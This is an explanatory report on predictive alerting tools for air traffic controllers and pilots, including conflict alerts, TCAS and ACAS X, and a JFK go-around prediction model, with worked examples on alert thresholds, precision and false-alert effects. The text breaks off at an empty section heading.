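# Predictive risk tools for air traffic controllers and flight crews: alert design, trust and effects on behaviour

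## What are predictive risk tools, and who acts on them?

A predictive risk tool is software that estimates the chance or timing of a hazardous event early enough for someone to act. In air traffic, the event may be two aircraft coming too close together, an aircraft arriving over an occupied runway, or a go-around, in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. Some of these tools are decades old and run in radar rooms and airliners all over the world. Others are trained on recorded flights and are still being tested. Nearly all of them give information or advice to a controller or pilot, who decides and acts.

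### Controllers and pilots

A controller's first duty is to keep aircraft apart. The separation minimum is the smallest distance that the rules allow between two aircraft, for example 3 nautical miles horizontally or 300 metres (1,000 feet) vertically. Aircraft need only one of the two, so one may pass directly over another. The minimum varies with the airspace. Trainees on the basic en route course at NATS, the British air traffic company, work to 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Trainees also learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft separated without further instructions, which leaves a margin when the radio is busy or the trainee's attention is elsewhere.

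Controllers divide the work by area. In US airport towers, a ground controller usually handles taxiing aircraft and a local controller handles the runway and the air close to it, according to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997). Approach controllers work in a radar room and guide flights into and out of the surrounding airports, mostly within 30 to 50 miles and below 10,000 feet, according to California Aeronautical University. En route controllers handle the long middle part of the flight. *We Guide You Home*, from the controllers' union NATCA, explains that a typical American en route centre covers more than 100,000 square miles and that its staff see aircraft only as targets on a screen. An airliner flying from New York to Los Angeles may talk to several dozen controllers, according to AVweb's *Well Structured ATC*, so a prediction that looks far enough ahead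 will often concern airspace that another controller handles.

Airliners have two pilots, who alternate between the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring. *AC 120-71B* (2017), a US Federal Aviation Administration circular to airlines, makes the pilot flying responsible for managing the flight path, even with the autopilot engaged. The pilot monitoring watches the path and the aircraft's systems, keeps up with controllers' instructions, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. If the aircraft is a little above its glide path, the pilot monitoring might call "one dot high" and expect the answer "correcting". If two such calls get no response, the airline's procedures may tell the pilot monitoring to take control and go around. *AC 120-71B* also warns that people find it hard to watch continuously for rare errors, and that they lapse in quiet periods as well as busy ones.

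A controller can change an aircraft's course only through its crew. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, describes the path from an alert to a change of course as two loosely coupled loops, one on the ground and one in the air. The controller notices the alert, decides what to do and radios an instruction. The crew hears it, accepts it, reads it back, and then changes the autopilot settings or flies the manoeuvre by hand. The controller listens to the read-back and watches the radar to see whether the aircraft responds. Each step takes time and can go wrong. Many crews share one frequency, and when two people transmit at once they can block each other.

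### From sensor to action

Every tool in this field goes through much the same stages. For example, one airliner might be cruising at 35,000 feet while a second climbs towards its path, passing 33,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute and cleared to stop at 34,000.

Predictive tools start with sensor data. Ground radar and the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers radar signals with identity and altitude, give the position of each aircraft every 4 to 10 seconds. The climbing aircraft gains more than 300 feet in 10 seconds, so the data are always slightly out of date. Some transponders report altitude in steps of 25 feet and others in steps of 100. Radar reflections can produce a false target where there is no aircraft, and an aircraft without an altitude-reporting transponder gets no conflict alert.

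A model then projects the data forward. If it assumes a straight line, it predicts that the climbing aircraft will reach 35,000 feet in one minute. If the ground system also receives the altitude that the crew has set on the autopilot, the model can end the climb at 34,000 feet and no longer predict a conflict. But the crew may have set 36,000 feet by mistake, in which case the straight-line projection was right. Turns can also cause false predictions. *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), an FAA-funded guide to controllers' alarms, describes aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways. For a while the aircraft point at each other, so the system predicts a collision even though both will keep turning towards their own runways.

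The model outputs a risk estimate, which may be a time until separation is lost, a predicted miss distance or a probability. A probability can be too high or too low for whole classes of flights, for instance those in weather that was rare in the data used to build the model. The tool alerts the operator when the predicted risk exceeds a set level, called the alert threshold. A low threshold leads to alerts about events that never happen, and a high one leads to late or missed alerts. EUROCONTROL tells providers not to expect conflict alerts to give adequate warning of every relevant situation.

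The display has to bring the alert to the operator's attention. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin report in *Validation of a new method for designing air traffic control alarms* that American en route centres use visual alerts without sound, so a controller who is looking elsewhere can miss them. A controller who sees the alert must then judge it, and EUROCONTROL notes that they may fail to recognise the reason for it for the same reasons they missed the danger. People look for information that supports what they have already decided. In the example, the controller remembers telling the second crew to stop at 34,000 feet and heard them read it back. This gives the controller a good reason to dismiss the alert, but doing so is dangerous if somebody has set the wrong altitude.

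Action is the last stage, and it may fail because the instruction goes to the wrong aircraft, arrives garbled, or reaches a crew too busy to respond quickly. Even a correct prediction that is promptly understood doesn't help if the aircraft has no time left to climb or turn.

### The tools by lead time

Lead time is the time between the alert and the predicted event. It largely settles who can use a prediction and for what.

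| Tool | Usual lead time | Who receives it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit collision avoidance | 20 to 48 seconds for a traffic advisory, 15 to 35 seconds for a resolution advisory | Pilots | A warning, then a vertical manoeuvre |
| Conflict alert | Up to about 2 minutes | Controller | A warning that identifies the aircraft |
| Go-around prediction | One to a few minutes | Mainly tower controllers | A probability, or an alert drawn from it |
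| Conflict probe | Up to 20 minutes for two aircraft, 40 minutes for restricted airspace | En route controller | A steady mark on the display |
| Traffic-flow prediction | Hours | Traffic-flow managers | Expected traffic against capacity |

Warnings with the shortest lead times go straight to the cockpit, because relaying them through controllers on the ground would take too long. Katz (2025) reviews the two generations of equipment that regulators have accepted, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) and its successor, ACAS X. A traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready; the FAA gives a threshold of 20 to 48 seconds for it. A resolution advisory then instructs them to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, and they should begin to respond within 5 seconds. These times are nominal, and a sudden manoeuvre by the other aircraft can leave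 much less.

Conflict alert, called short-term conflict alert (STCA) in Europe, leaves the controller time for little more than one response. EUROCONTROL requires enough warning for every step from the controller recognising the alert to the aircraft completing a manoeuvre, but only where the geometry of the conflict permits. The ground and cockpit systems work independently, and although designers would like the controller's alert to come at least 30 seconds before the cockpit system's first resolution advisory, it sometimes comes after.

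Go-around prediction, which the European research project SafeOPS developed for tower controllers, serves a different purpose. A go-around is a normal and safe manoeuvre, but it may bring the aircraft into conflict with other traffic, such as a departure just ahead. With a minute's notice, the controller can hold that departure on the ground.

The conflict probe is a planning tool. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin's 2023 paper says it can predict any loss of separation up to 40 minutes ahead, but in the later handbook they keep that figure for airspace violations and give 20 minutes for conflicts between pairs of aircraft. At 480 knots an airliner covers 160 nautical miles in 20 minutes, and in that time wind, speed changes and other controllers' instructions can make the forecast wrong. The American probe therefore alerts only when a conflict reaches a set level of certainty. Hours ahead, it hardly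 matters which individual aircraft might conflict. Flow managers want to know whether too many flights will reach a sector or an airport together, and they can delay departures or change routes.

Organisations also treat tools that look further ahead differently from conflict alert. EUROCONTROL classes conflict alert as a safety net, whose only purpose is to increase safety. Managers must ignore it when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take, and it should not change how controllers work. A decision support tool may both raise capacity and change how controllers work. Controllers who start to plan around a probe depend on it in a way that nobody should depend on a safety net.

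### Fixed rules and learned probabilities

The older tools extrapolate a flight path by fixed rules. American conflict alerts use dead reckoning, which assumes the aircraft will keep its present speed and direction. The conflict probe adds the planned route and a more detailed model of the trajectory. TCAS first divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. Aircraft 6 nautical miles apart that close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile a second, would meet in 24 seconds at that rate.

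Division alone fails when aircraft drift together slowly. At 1.2 nautical miles apart and a closing speed of 36 knots, it gives two minutes, although the aircraft are already close enough for a small turn to bring them together. TCAS therefore uses a modified time,

τ = (r − D²/r) / v,

where r is the distance, v the closing speed and D a distance that the designers set for each band of altitude. With D at 1 nautical mile, the two minutes shrink to about 37 seconds, which can be short enough for a traffic advisory.

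A learned tool has no such formula for the event. Its developers collect data from thousands of past flights, including what the sensors showed (height, speed, wind, the gap to the aircraft ahead) and how each flight ended. They then fit a model that uses the sensor data to estimate the probability of an outcome. This suits events like go-arounds, which have many causes and no single geometry, but it makes the output harder to check. A controller can look at two radar tracks and see why the aircraft would converge if both flew straight. An estimate of 30 percent can be checked only over many flights, by seeing whether about 30 of every 100 flights given that estimate end in a go-around.

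ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, falls between these types. Its engineers used statistical models of encounters to precompute tables that give each possible advisory a penalty in each situation. In flight, the system looks up the penalties, adjusts them for current conditions and picks the advisory with the lowest penalty, but it does not learn as it operates.

### Informing, advising and acting

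Predictive tools differ in who decides how to respond to a predicted risk. A conflict alert identifies a problem and leaves the remedy to the controller. A resolution advisory gives the crew a manoeuvre to fly, and they must follow it even against a controller's instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. A few systems can carry out the response themselves. On some Airbus aircraft, for example, the autopilot can fly the resolution advisory while the crew watches.

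Carvell and colleagues write that controllers' tools identify conflicts and predict paths without suggesting what to do. This is still generally true, but the runway surveillance system at large American airports has a "Go Around!" alarm, which Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite as a suggested action. The controller still has to pass it on to the flight crew.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

The terms used to judge these tools are easiest to understand through a numerical example. In a hypothetical trial, a go-around predictor runs during 1,000 approaches with its display switched off, so nobody can react to its predictions.

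| | Go-around | Landing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool alerts | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Tool stays silent | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of approaches in which the event occurs, is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. The tool produces 32 false alerts, which are alerts for an event that would not have happened, and misses 2 events. Its precision, the share of alerts followed by the event, is 8 in 40, or 20 percent. Its recall, the share of events for which it alerted, is 8 in 10, or 80 percent. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when events are this rare, because a tool that never alerted would classify 990 approaches correctly, compared with 966 for this tool.

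A nuisance alert meets the tool's criteria but is of no use to the operator. If the crew had already announced the go-around in 3 of the 8 correct cases, those alerts would still count towards precision, but the controller would learn nothing from them. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin note that American ground systems give controllers no way to indicate that they have seen a hazard and dealt with it, which is partly why such alerts are common.

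Publications use the terms "false alert" and "nuisance alert" differently, which changes the counts. EUROCONTROL describes a typical false alert as one caused by bad data, such as a radar reflection, and a nuisance alert as one that follows the rules but serves no operational purpose. Under this usage, many of the 32 wrong forecasts above could count as nuisance alerts, because the tool applied its threshold correctly.

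Switching the display on also makes the tool's precision harder to measure. If a controller responds to an alert by slowing the aircraft to widen the gap ahead, the aircraft may then land normally. The record shows an alert without a go-around, which looks just like a false alert. Precision measured in live operations can therefore make a useful tool look worse than it is.

Compliance means that the operator acts when the tool alerts, and reliance means that the operator takes its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin take the distinction from the psychologist Joachim Meyer. In the table, compliance concerns the 40 alerts and reliance the 960 silences. A controller who complied with every alert would prepare for 32 go-arounds that never came, while one who relied on every silence would be unprepared for two that did.

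## How sure should a tool be before it alerts?

Raising the alert threshold would spare the controller some of those 32 needless preparations, but it would probably also turn some of the 8 correct alerts into misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alert does and how much a timely, correct one helps.

### The cost rule

Suppose a tower controller responds to a go-around alert by holding the next departure on the ground. If the arriving aircraft lands after all, the airport has wasted a gap in the traffic and the waiting flight has lost a minute or two. Let C measure these losses. If the aircraft does go around, the controller has kept it clear of a departure climbing out just ahead. Let L measure this benefit, in the same units as C, minus the losses from the delay. Let p be the probability of a go-around, given the data the tool has received.

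Alerting gains L with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays when

pL > (1 − p)C,

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

If L equals C, the tool should alert when the probability of the event is above 50 percent. If L is 19 times C, the threshold falls to 1 in 20, or 5 percent. Alerts issued exactly at that threshold will be false 19 times out of 20, but on average alerting will be no worse than staying silent. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong. A low threshold may be right for a collision warning, where a miss can lead to hundreds of deaths, and wrong for a forecast of a minor delay.

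The hard part is estimating C and L. An airport can work out what a wasted departure slot costs, but C should also include how a false alert affects the controller's response to the next alert, which is much harder to estimate.

The expected benefit of a true alert also shrinks as time runs out. If the alert has a chance s of coming early enough to help, its expected benefit is sL and the threshold becomes C / (C + sL). If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1 percent when the alert is sure to come in time and about 9 percent when s is one in ten. When s is zero, the threshold is 100 percent and no alert is worth giving.

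### Rare events and precision

The cost rule applies to one flight at a time. To see what a threshold does over thousands of flights, developers need three rates: the base rate b, the recall r, and the false-alert rate f, which is the share of uneventful flights that trigger an alert. Among N flights there are Nb events, and the tool alerts for rNb of them. The other N(1 − b) flights produce fN(1 − b) false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives

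precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When events are rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so precision depends mostly on how f compares with b. If only one flight in a thousand has the event, even a false-alert rate of 1 percent produces at least about ten false alerts for every true one.

*Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a model from the University of California, Berkeley, and uses data from 585,680 real arrivals at New York's John F. Kennedy airport (JFK) in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Of these, 2,302 (0.39 percent) went around. The model is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Every half mile from 10 nautical miles out, it receives the aircraft's speed, its deviation from the glide path, the gap to the aircraft ahead, the wind, the number of objects on the runway and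 several dozen other inputs. It then outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the chance of a go-around.

The researchers trained the network on 70 percent of the flights, used 20 percent to decide when to stop training, and kept 10 percent for testing. The test flights included 231 go-arounds. At 10 nautical miles the model had a recall of 0.918 and a precision of 0.586. The first two rows below show approximate counts based on the model's published rates, and the last row is hypothetical.

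| Distance from runway | Go-arounds still to come | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 nautical miles | 231 | 212 | 150 | 59% |
| 1 nautical mile | 67 | 62 | 122 | 34% |
| 10 nautical miles, go-arounds ten times rarer | 23 | 21 | 150 | 12% |

The 150 false alerts came from about 58,300 landings, a false-alert rate of roughly one in 390. At an airport where go-arounds were ten times rarer, the same recall and false-alert rate would give a precision of only 12 percent, even though the model would distinguish go-arounds from landings just as well.

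The same thing happens within the JFK data. By 1 nautical mile, 164 of the 231 go-arounds had already begun, which left 67 for the model to identify. It identified 93 percent of them and produced fewer false alerts than it had farther out, but precision still fell to 34 percent because so few go-arounds remained.

Go-around rates at JFK also differ by runway, from 0.19 per 100 arrivals on runway 31R to 1.11 on runway 04L. If recall and the false-alert rate were the same on both runways, about 40 percent of alerts would be correct on 31R and 80 percent on 04L. In practice these two rates would differ somewhat between runways, since the model takes the runway into account. But a controller who learned to trust the tool on one runway could easily misjudge it on another.

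For nine out of ten alerts to be right at 10 nautical miles, with the same recall, the model's false alert rate would have to fall to about one in 2,500 landings, less than a sixth of its present rate.

### How far to trust the JFK figures

The published results probably flatter the model. Ding and colleagues chose the alert threshold separately at each distance, and they did so on the test flights, by looking for the threshold with the best F2 score. This score combines precision P and recall R:

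F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

The paper misprints the top of the fraction as 5P + R, which would give an impossible score of 1.18 at 10 nautical miles, but the values in its results table fit the correct formula. A threshold chosen for its score on one set of flights will usually do a little worse on new ones. The team also appears to have used these scores to choose among 1,296 candidate networks, which could further inflate the result by chance. They could have made both choices on the 460 go-arounds in the validation set and run the test once at the end.

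They also made the test easier by shuffling the flights at random before splitting them, so two arrivals from the same stormy evening could end up one in the training data and the other in the test data. A tool in service has to predict evenings that are not in its training data. Testing on a later year would come closer to that.

The paper also misinterprets its recall of about 0.9 as predicting "approximately one out of three to five go-arounds", when it means predicting about nine out of ten. Accuracy is not a useful measure here because go-arounds are so rare. The model reached 99.71 percent accuracy at 10 nautical miles, but a tool that never alerted would have reached 99.61 percent. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, discussed the limits of accuracy as a measure for medical images, where disease can be just as rare.

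A more serious problem for the cost rule is that the scores are not calibrated, meaning they don't match actual go-around rates. At 1 nautical mile, the model alerts when the score exceeds 0.470. If the scores were true probabilities, more than 47 percent of those alerts would be right, but only 33.7 percent were.

The choice of threshold at 10 nautical miles points the same way. In terms of counts, F2 is

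5 × true alerts / (5 × true alerts + 4 × misses + false alerts).

Lowering the threshold to include one more flight with go-around probability p adds, on average, 5p to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom. This raises F2 if 5p is greater than the current F2, so with calibrated scores the best threshold would be F2 divided by 5. At 10 nautical miles F2 was 0.82, which gives a threshold of about 0.16, but the team's search found 0.626. A flight scored 0.63 may therefore have a real go-around probability closer to 16 percent. The training method probably contributed to this difference by giving extra weight to the rare go-arounds.

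The model may still rank flights well, and a developer can correct its scores by checking, on a separate set of flights, how often flights in each score range end in a go-around. Until someone does this, a score of 0.6 shouldn't be treated as a 60 percent probability in the cost rule. But the team's demonstration web page displays the score as a go-around probability, for example 11 percent for a Delta flight in February 2024.

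Live use adds errors that the test left out. In the historical data, the researchers knew which runway each aircraft was heading for, but a live tool has to infer it from the flight path. Their method of inferring the runway was right for around 90 percent of flights at 10 nautical miles and nearly all flights inside 8. If the tool infers the wrong runway, it will often also use the wrong aircraft ahead and the wrong gap.

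Some of the false alerts, however, may have been good warnings. Ding and colleagues cite research which found that only about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around. If the model alerts for a fast, high approach and the crew lands anyway, the alert counts as false, although the airline's rules may have required a go-around. A tower controller, who wants to know whether the runway will be free, would still call the alert false, but the airline's safety department might not.

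### Lead time against certainty

The recall of 92 percent at 10 nautical miles is surprisingly high, because at typical approach speeds the aircraft is still about four minutes from landing, and many causes of a go-around, such as a departure that is slow to leave the runway, arise later. Gariel, Spieser and Frazzoli (2011) had much less success in an older study, *On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds*, which tried to warn of risky periods at San Francisco airport. For every minute between 7:00 and 23:00 they recorded 135 facts about the airport and its surroundings, including the numbers of inbound and taxiing aircraft, delays and the cloud ceiling, but nothing about how individual aircraft were flying their approaches. They fitted a statistical classifier to data from 2006 to 2008 and kept 2009 for testing.

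In the main example from Gariel and colleagues, the alert is on 15 percent of the time and captures 39 percent of go-arounds. They put the risk during alerts at 9 times the risk at other times, but these percentages imply only about 3.6 times, since (39/15) / (61/85) is 3.6. The alert would be on for almost two and a half hours of a 16-hour day. They found 2,155 go-arounds in four years, or about 1.4 million daytime minutes, so perhaps one alert minute in 250 would include a go-around, though gaps in the data make this a rough figure. They concede that the alert would have to be on much of the time to capture most go-arounds.

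A controller can't hold every departure for two and a half hours. Such an alert might help a supervisor decide how many people to put on a shift, but it doesn't identify an aircraft to act on. Part of the gap between the two studies must come from the data, because the JFK model receives the position and speed of each aircraft and of the one ahead of it. It's hard to say how much comes from the JFK model's more favourable test.

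Engineers often plot recall against the false-alert rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A very high threshold puts the tool at the bottom left, with no alerts, and a very low one puts it at the top right, with an alert for everything. A better tool has a curve that passes closer to the top left corner, whereas changing the threshold only moves a tool along its existing curve.

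The cost rule picks a point on this curve. Lowering the threshold a little is worthwhile if the gain in recall, divided by the rise in the false-alert rate, exceeds

(1 − b)C / (bL).

At JFK's base rate, and with L at 19 times C, this comes to about 13. Raising the false alert rate by 0.1 percentage points is then acceptable only if it raises recall by at least 1.3 points. When events are rare, the best threshold is towards the steep left end of the curve, where there are very few false alerts.

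Recall counts every alert that precedes an event, even one that comes too late to be useful. Kuchar (1995), in *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems*, addressed this with the system operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of a successful alert against the probability of a false alarm (MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces the graph in its course slides). A successful alert leaves enough time for the response to prevent the harm. An early alert is likely to succeed but also likely to be unnecessary, because the aircraft may still turn or level off without prompting. Waiting makes a larger share of alerts necessary, but fewer of them succeed. A faster response raises the chance of success at the same false-alarm probability, so better radio procedures or training can improve an alerting system without changing its software.

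A tool can also wait for the next radar update before deciding whether to alert. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that two aircraft are on course to collide, and that a successful alert has a value of 99 units and a false alert a value of −1. If the danger is real, an alert now would succeed 98 percent of the time, so its average value is 0.1 × 0.98 × 99 − 0.9 × 1, or about 8.8 units. Ten seconds later the tracks will show whether the danger is real, but an alert will then succeed only 95 percent of the time. Waiting avoids false alerts and has an average value of 0.1 × 0.95 × 99, or about 9.4 units. The tool should therefore wait, even though 10 percent is far above the threshold of roughly 1 percent that applies when it must either alert now or stay silent. If the chance of success dropped to 80 percent in those ten seconds, waiting would be worth only 7.9 units and the tool should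 alert at once.

### How ACAS X chooses when to alert

Every second, ACAS X makes this comparison between acting and waiting. TCAS's developers started with simple fixed rules and over the years added many exceptions for noisy data and unexpected manoeuvres. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) describes the resulting logic as hand-crafted, with rules whose justification has been lost.

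For ACAS X, a computer calculates the table of penalties from a model of encounters and a set of costs. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos helped develop this method at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and explain it in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). The engineers divide encounters into as many as 10 million states, each a combination of the aircraft's positions and speeds. In every state, the system can issue one of several advisories or none. A statistical model gives the probability of each possible state one second later, allowing for slow pilot responses and unexpected manoeuvres.

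The engineers then assign the costs. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a very large cost. An advisory has a small one, and there are further costs for reversing its direction or demanding a faster climb or descent. For each state s the computer finds the action a with the lowest expected total cost:

J(s) = minimum over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ].

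Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and J(s′) is the expected cost from then on. The calculation starts at the moment of possible collision, when the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time. This technique, called dynamic programming, accounts for every possible path without listing them all. In 2012 the calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

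Sensor measurements in flight are imprecise, so ACAS X assigns a weight to each possible state it considers and looks for the action with the lowest weighted penalty. TCAS works from a single best estimate. The probability threshold at which ACAS X alerts varies with the time left, the uncertainty and the manoeuvres the aircraft can still make.

In a simplified version of the method, two aircraft are in level flight and pilots always take 5 seconds to respond. When the aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the best action is sometimes to delay the alert until it becomes clearer which one will be higher, because an early guess might send a crew the wrong way and require a reversal. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay. The simplified system gives no alert in the last 5 seconds, because nobody could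 respond in time. The real ACAS X allows for a range of response times, including very quick ones, so a late alert can still be worthwhile.

How well an optimised alert works depends on the assumptions behind it. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that logic designed as if all pilots respond in one fixed way can become less safe when real pilots respond differently. They therefore included varied responses in their model.

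### Fewer unnecessary alerts

In American monitoring data, more than 80 percent of TCAS advisories came during normal operations, which left a lot of room for improvement. About half involved two aircraft flying 500 feet apart vertically, as they may when one pilot has the other aircraft in sight. TCAS projects flight paths in a straight line, so it can't distinguish a planned 500-foot gap from a mistake.

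The 2012 tests replayed and simulated the same encounters with TCAS and ACAS X. ACAS X reduced the overall alert rate by 40 percent and collision risk by 47 percent. It gave 56 percent fewer alerts for aircraft separated by 500 feet. But on approaches to parallel runways it gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of over a third. The engineers had not included these approaches in the model used for the optimisation, so the system treated two aircraft flying side by side to their own runways as a likely collision. They later developed a separate table for such operations. This table applies only to an aircraft that the crew selects.

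*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning the system's penalties over fifteen months. The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. Early versions also gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind, which tell a crew to climb or descend. To reduce these, the team added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one.

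By the ninth round, ACAS X gave 59 percent fewer alerts than TCAS (the figure in the paper's summary; one passage has 50 percent) and 28 percent fewer disruptive alerts. Simulated collision risk was also 59 percent lower. The engineers adjusted the costs until the system behaved in ways that experts found acceptable and performed at least as well as TCAS on nearly every measure. They did not base any of the costs on measurements of what an alert does to a crew or an airline. This is a reasonable way to design a warning, but it makes the C in the cost rule a setting that people tune by judgement.

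Planned 500-foot separation is rare in Europe, so European traffic provided a separate test. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared the two systems in simulations with standard pilot responses. Resolution advisories fell from 1,624 to 638, or about 60 percent, in close encounters taken from radar recordings, and by 45 percent in encounters generated by a statistical model. The main source of unwanted advisories in Europe is an aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet from another in level flight. In the radar encounters, advisories in this situation fell by 86 percent.

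When pilots followed their advisories, the safety gain was between 16 and 24 percent, smaller than in the American tests. ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency, puts the reduction in the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 20 percent. These later figures are a better guide to the system that regulators accepted than the 59 percent from 2013, which came from a prototype and a different set of encounters. FlightGlobal reports that European Union law now allows airliners to carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS.

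With fewer alerts overall, ACAS Xa also gave no warning in more of the cases where a crew might have wanted one. The radar recordings contained 86 very close encounters, which near airports meant aircraft passing within half a nautical mile and 400 feet of each other. TCAS gave no corrective advisory in 2 of them and ACAS Xa gave none in 13, all involving aircraft that converged very slowly. European acceptance criteria allowed about 4 such cases. When the other aircraft had no collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa failed to give a traffic advisory at least 5 seconds before the resolution advisory in 104 encounters, compared with 71 for TCAS. When both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa was slightly less safe than TCAS between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, although the risk was tiny with either system.

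American and European working groups accepted the missing advisories in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower overall risk, because the simulations showed no substantial effect on collisions. EUROCONTROL recommended informing crews in training material that some very close encounters will bring no resolution advisory.

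## What do false alerts do to the people who receive them?

The most serious harm from a false alert may be its effect on how people respond to the next alert. If a controller who has held thirty departures because of false alerts then ignores a correct one, two aircraft may collide. Psychologists hypothesize that people who receive many false alerts start responding late, or not at all, to every alert, including the true ones. They call this the cry-wolf effect, and Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it in 1983.

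Some of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), an FAA study, cites research in which operating-room alarms sounded as often as every four and a half minutes, and up to 75 percent were false or of no use. It also cites a study in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4 percent of alarms. A low response rate doesn't prove harm, because people are right to ignore false alarms. False alarms do harm when they lead people to ignore true alarms as well, or to act on them more slowly.

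### Compliance and reliance

Wickens and Colcombe argue in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007) that false alerts and missed events should affect people differently, drawing on Meyer's work and on experiments by Dixon and Wickens. False alerts should reduce compliance, because an operator who expects an alert to be wrong will finish other work before checking it. Misses should reduce reliance, since an operator who has seen the tool miss a conflict will keep checking the traffic when it gives no alert, and will have less attention for everything else.

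Lowering the alert threshold produces more false alerts and fewer misses, so compliance should fall and reliance should rise. Operators would respond more slowly to alerts but do better at other tasks between them. But more alerts also mean more interruptions, which could cancel out that gain. Earlier experiments gave mixed results on this point.

### An experiment with student pilots

Wickens and Colcombe tested these predictions in two experiments, each with twelve student pilots. To simulate flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target in the middle of a screen. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds on a traffic display in the corner. If an aircraft was going to pass within 3 nautical miles, the pilot had to click on it to choose a way round. An imperfect alerting system helped the pilots, and the researchers told them it would make mistakes of both kinds.

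Each pilot used a spoken alert and a visual one that coloured the border of the traffic display. Each also used a simple conflict alert and a three-level version that added a middle warning for close cases. The cursor was sometimes stable and sometimes hard to control. The alert threshold differed between the two experiments, so the comparison below is between two groups of pilots. The error counts are for the simple alert.

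| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alerts per 80 aircraft | 10 | 16 |
| Missed conflicts per 80 aircraft | 10 | 4 |
| Pilots' ability to detect conflicts (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Average tracking error | 273.7 | 244.7 |

The measure d′ describes how well someone distinguishes conflicts from safe passes, and a score of zero means guessing. For a person equally prone to both kinds of error, a score of 1.89 corresponds to about 83 percent correct judgements and 3.38 to about 95 percent. The pilots with the lower threshold also kept the cursor about 11 percent closer to its target. This fits the prediction about reliance, since pilots who trust that no alert means no conflict can spend more time on the tracking task.

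The evidence for a cry-wolf effect was much weaker. Overall, the threshold did not significantly affect response times. Pilots with the lower threshold were up to a second slower, but only when the cursor was stable or, less certainly, when they had the three-level alert. Wickens and Colcombe also measured compliance by how quickly pilots responded to correct alerts, and reliance by how slowly they found conflicts the system had missed. With the simple alert, both were higher at the lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe nevertheless report in their abstract that compliance fell, and at one point in their discussion they state the reliance result backwards.

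The large improvement in detection is hard to explain, because the software was only slightly better in the second experiment, with a d′ of 1.54 instead of 1.33. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots who waited longer saw more of how each encounter developed, but they concede that this doesn't account for all of the improvement. Each group had only twelve people, so some of the improvement may reflect differences between the pilots.

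In the first experiment, pilots detected conflicts better with spoken alerts than with visual ones (d′ of 2.14 against 1.37), and speech did not disturb their tracking. In the second, which had more alerts, detection was almost the same with spoken and visual alerts (d′ of 3.41 and 3.34), and tracking was slightly worse with speech. The three-level alert had no general benefit, and in the first experiment it made tracking worse, mostly when the alert was visual.

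On this evidence, designers should accept some extra false alerts to avoid misses. But about 70 percent of the alerts in the second experiment were correct, a far higher share than in many working systems, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying the result to systems in which most alerts are false. The effect of false alerts on other tasks is also unsettled. In a dissertation on the same questions, Colcombe found that higher false-alarm rates worsened both tracking and working memory.

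### Conflict alerts at five American centres

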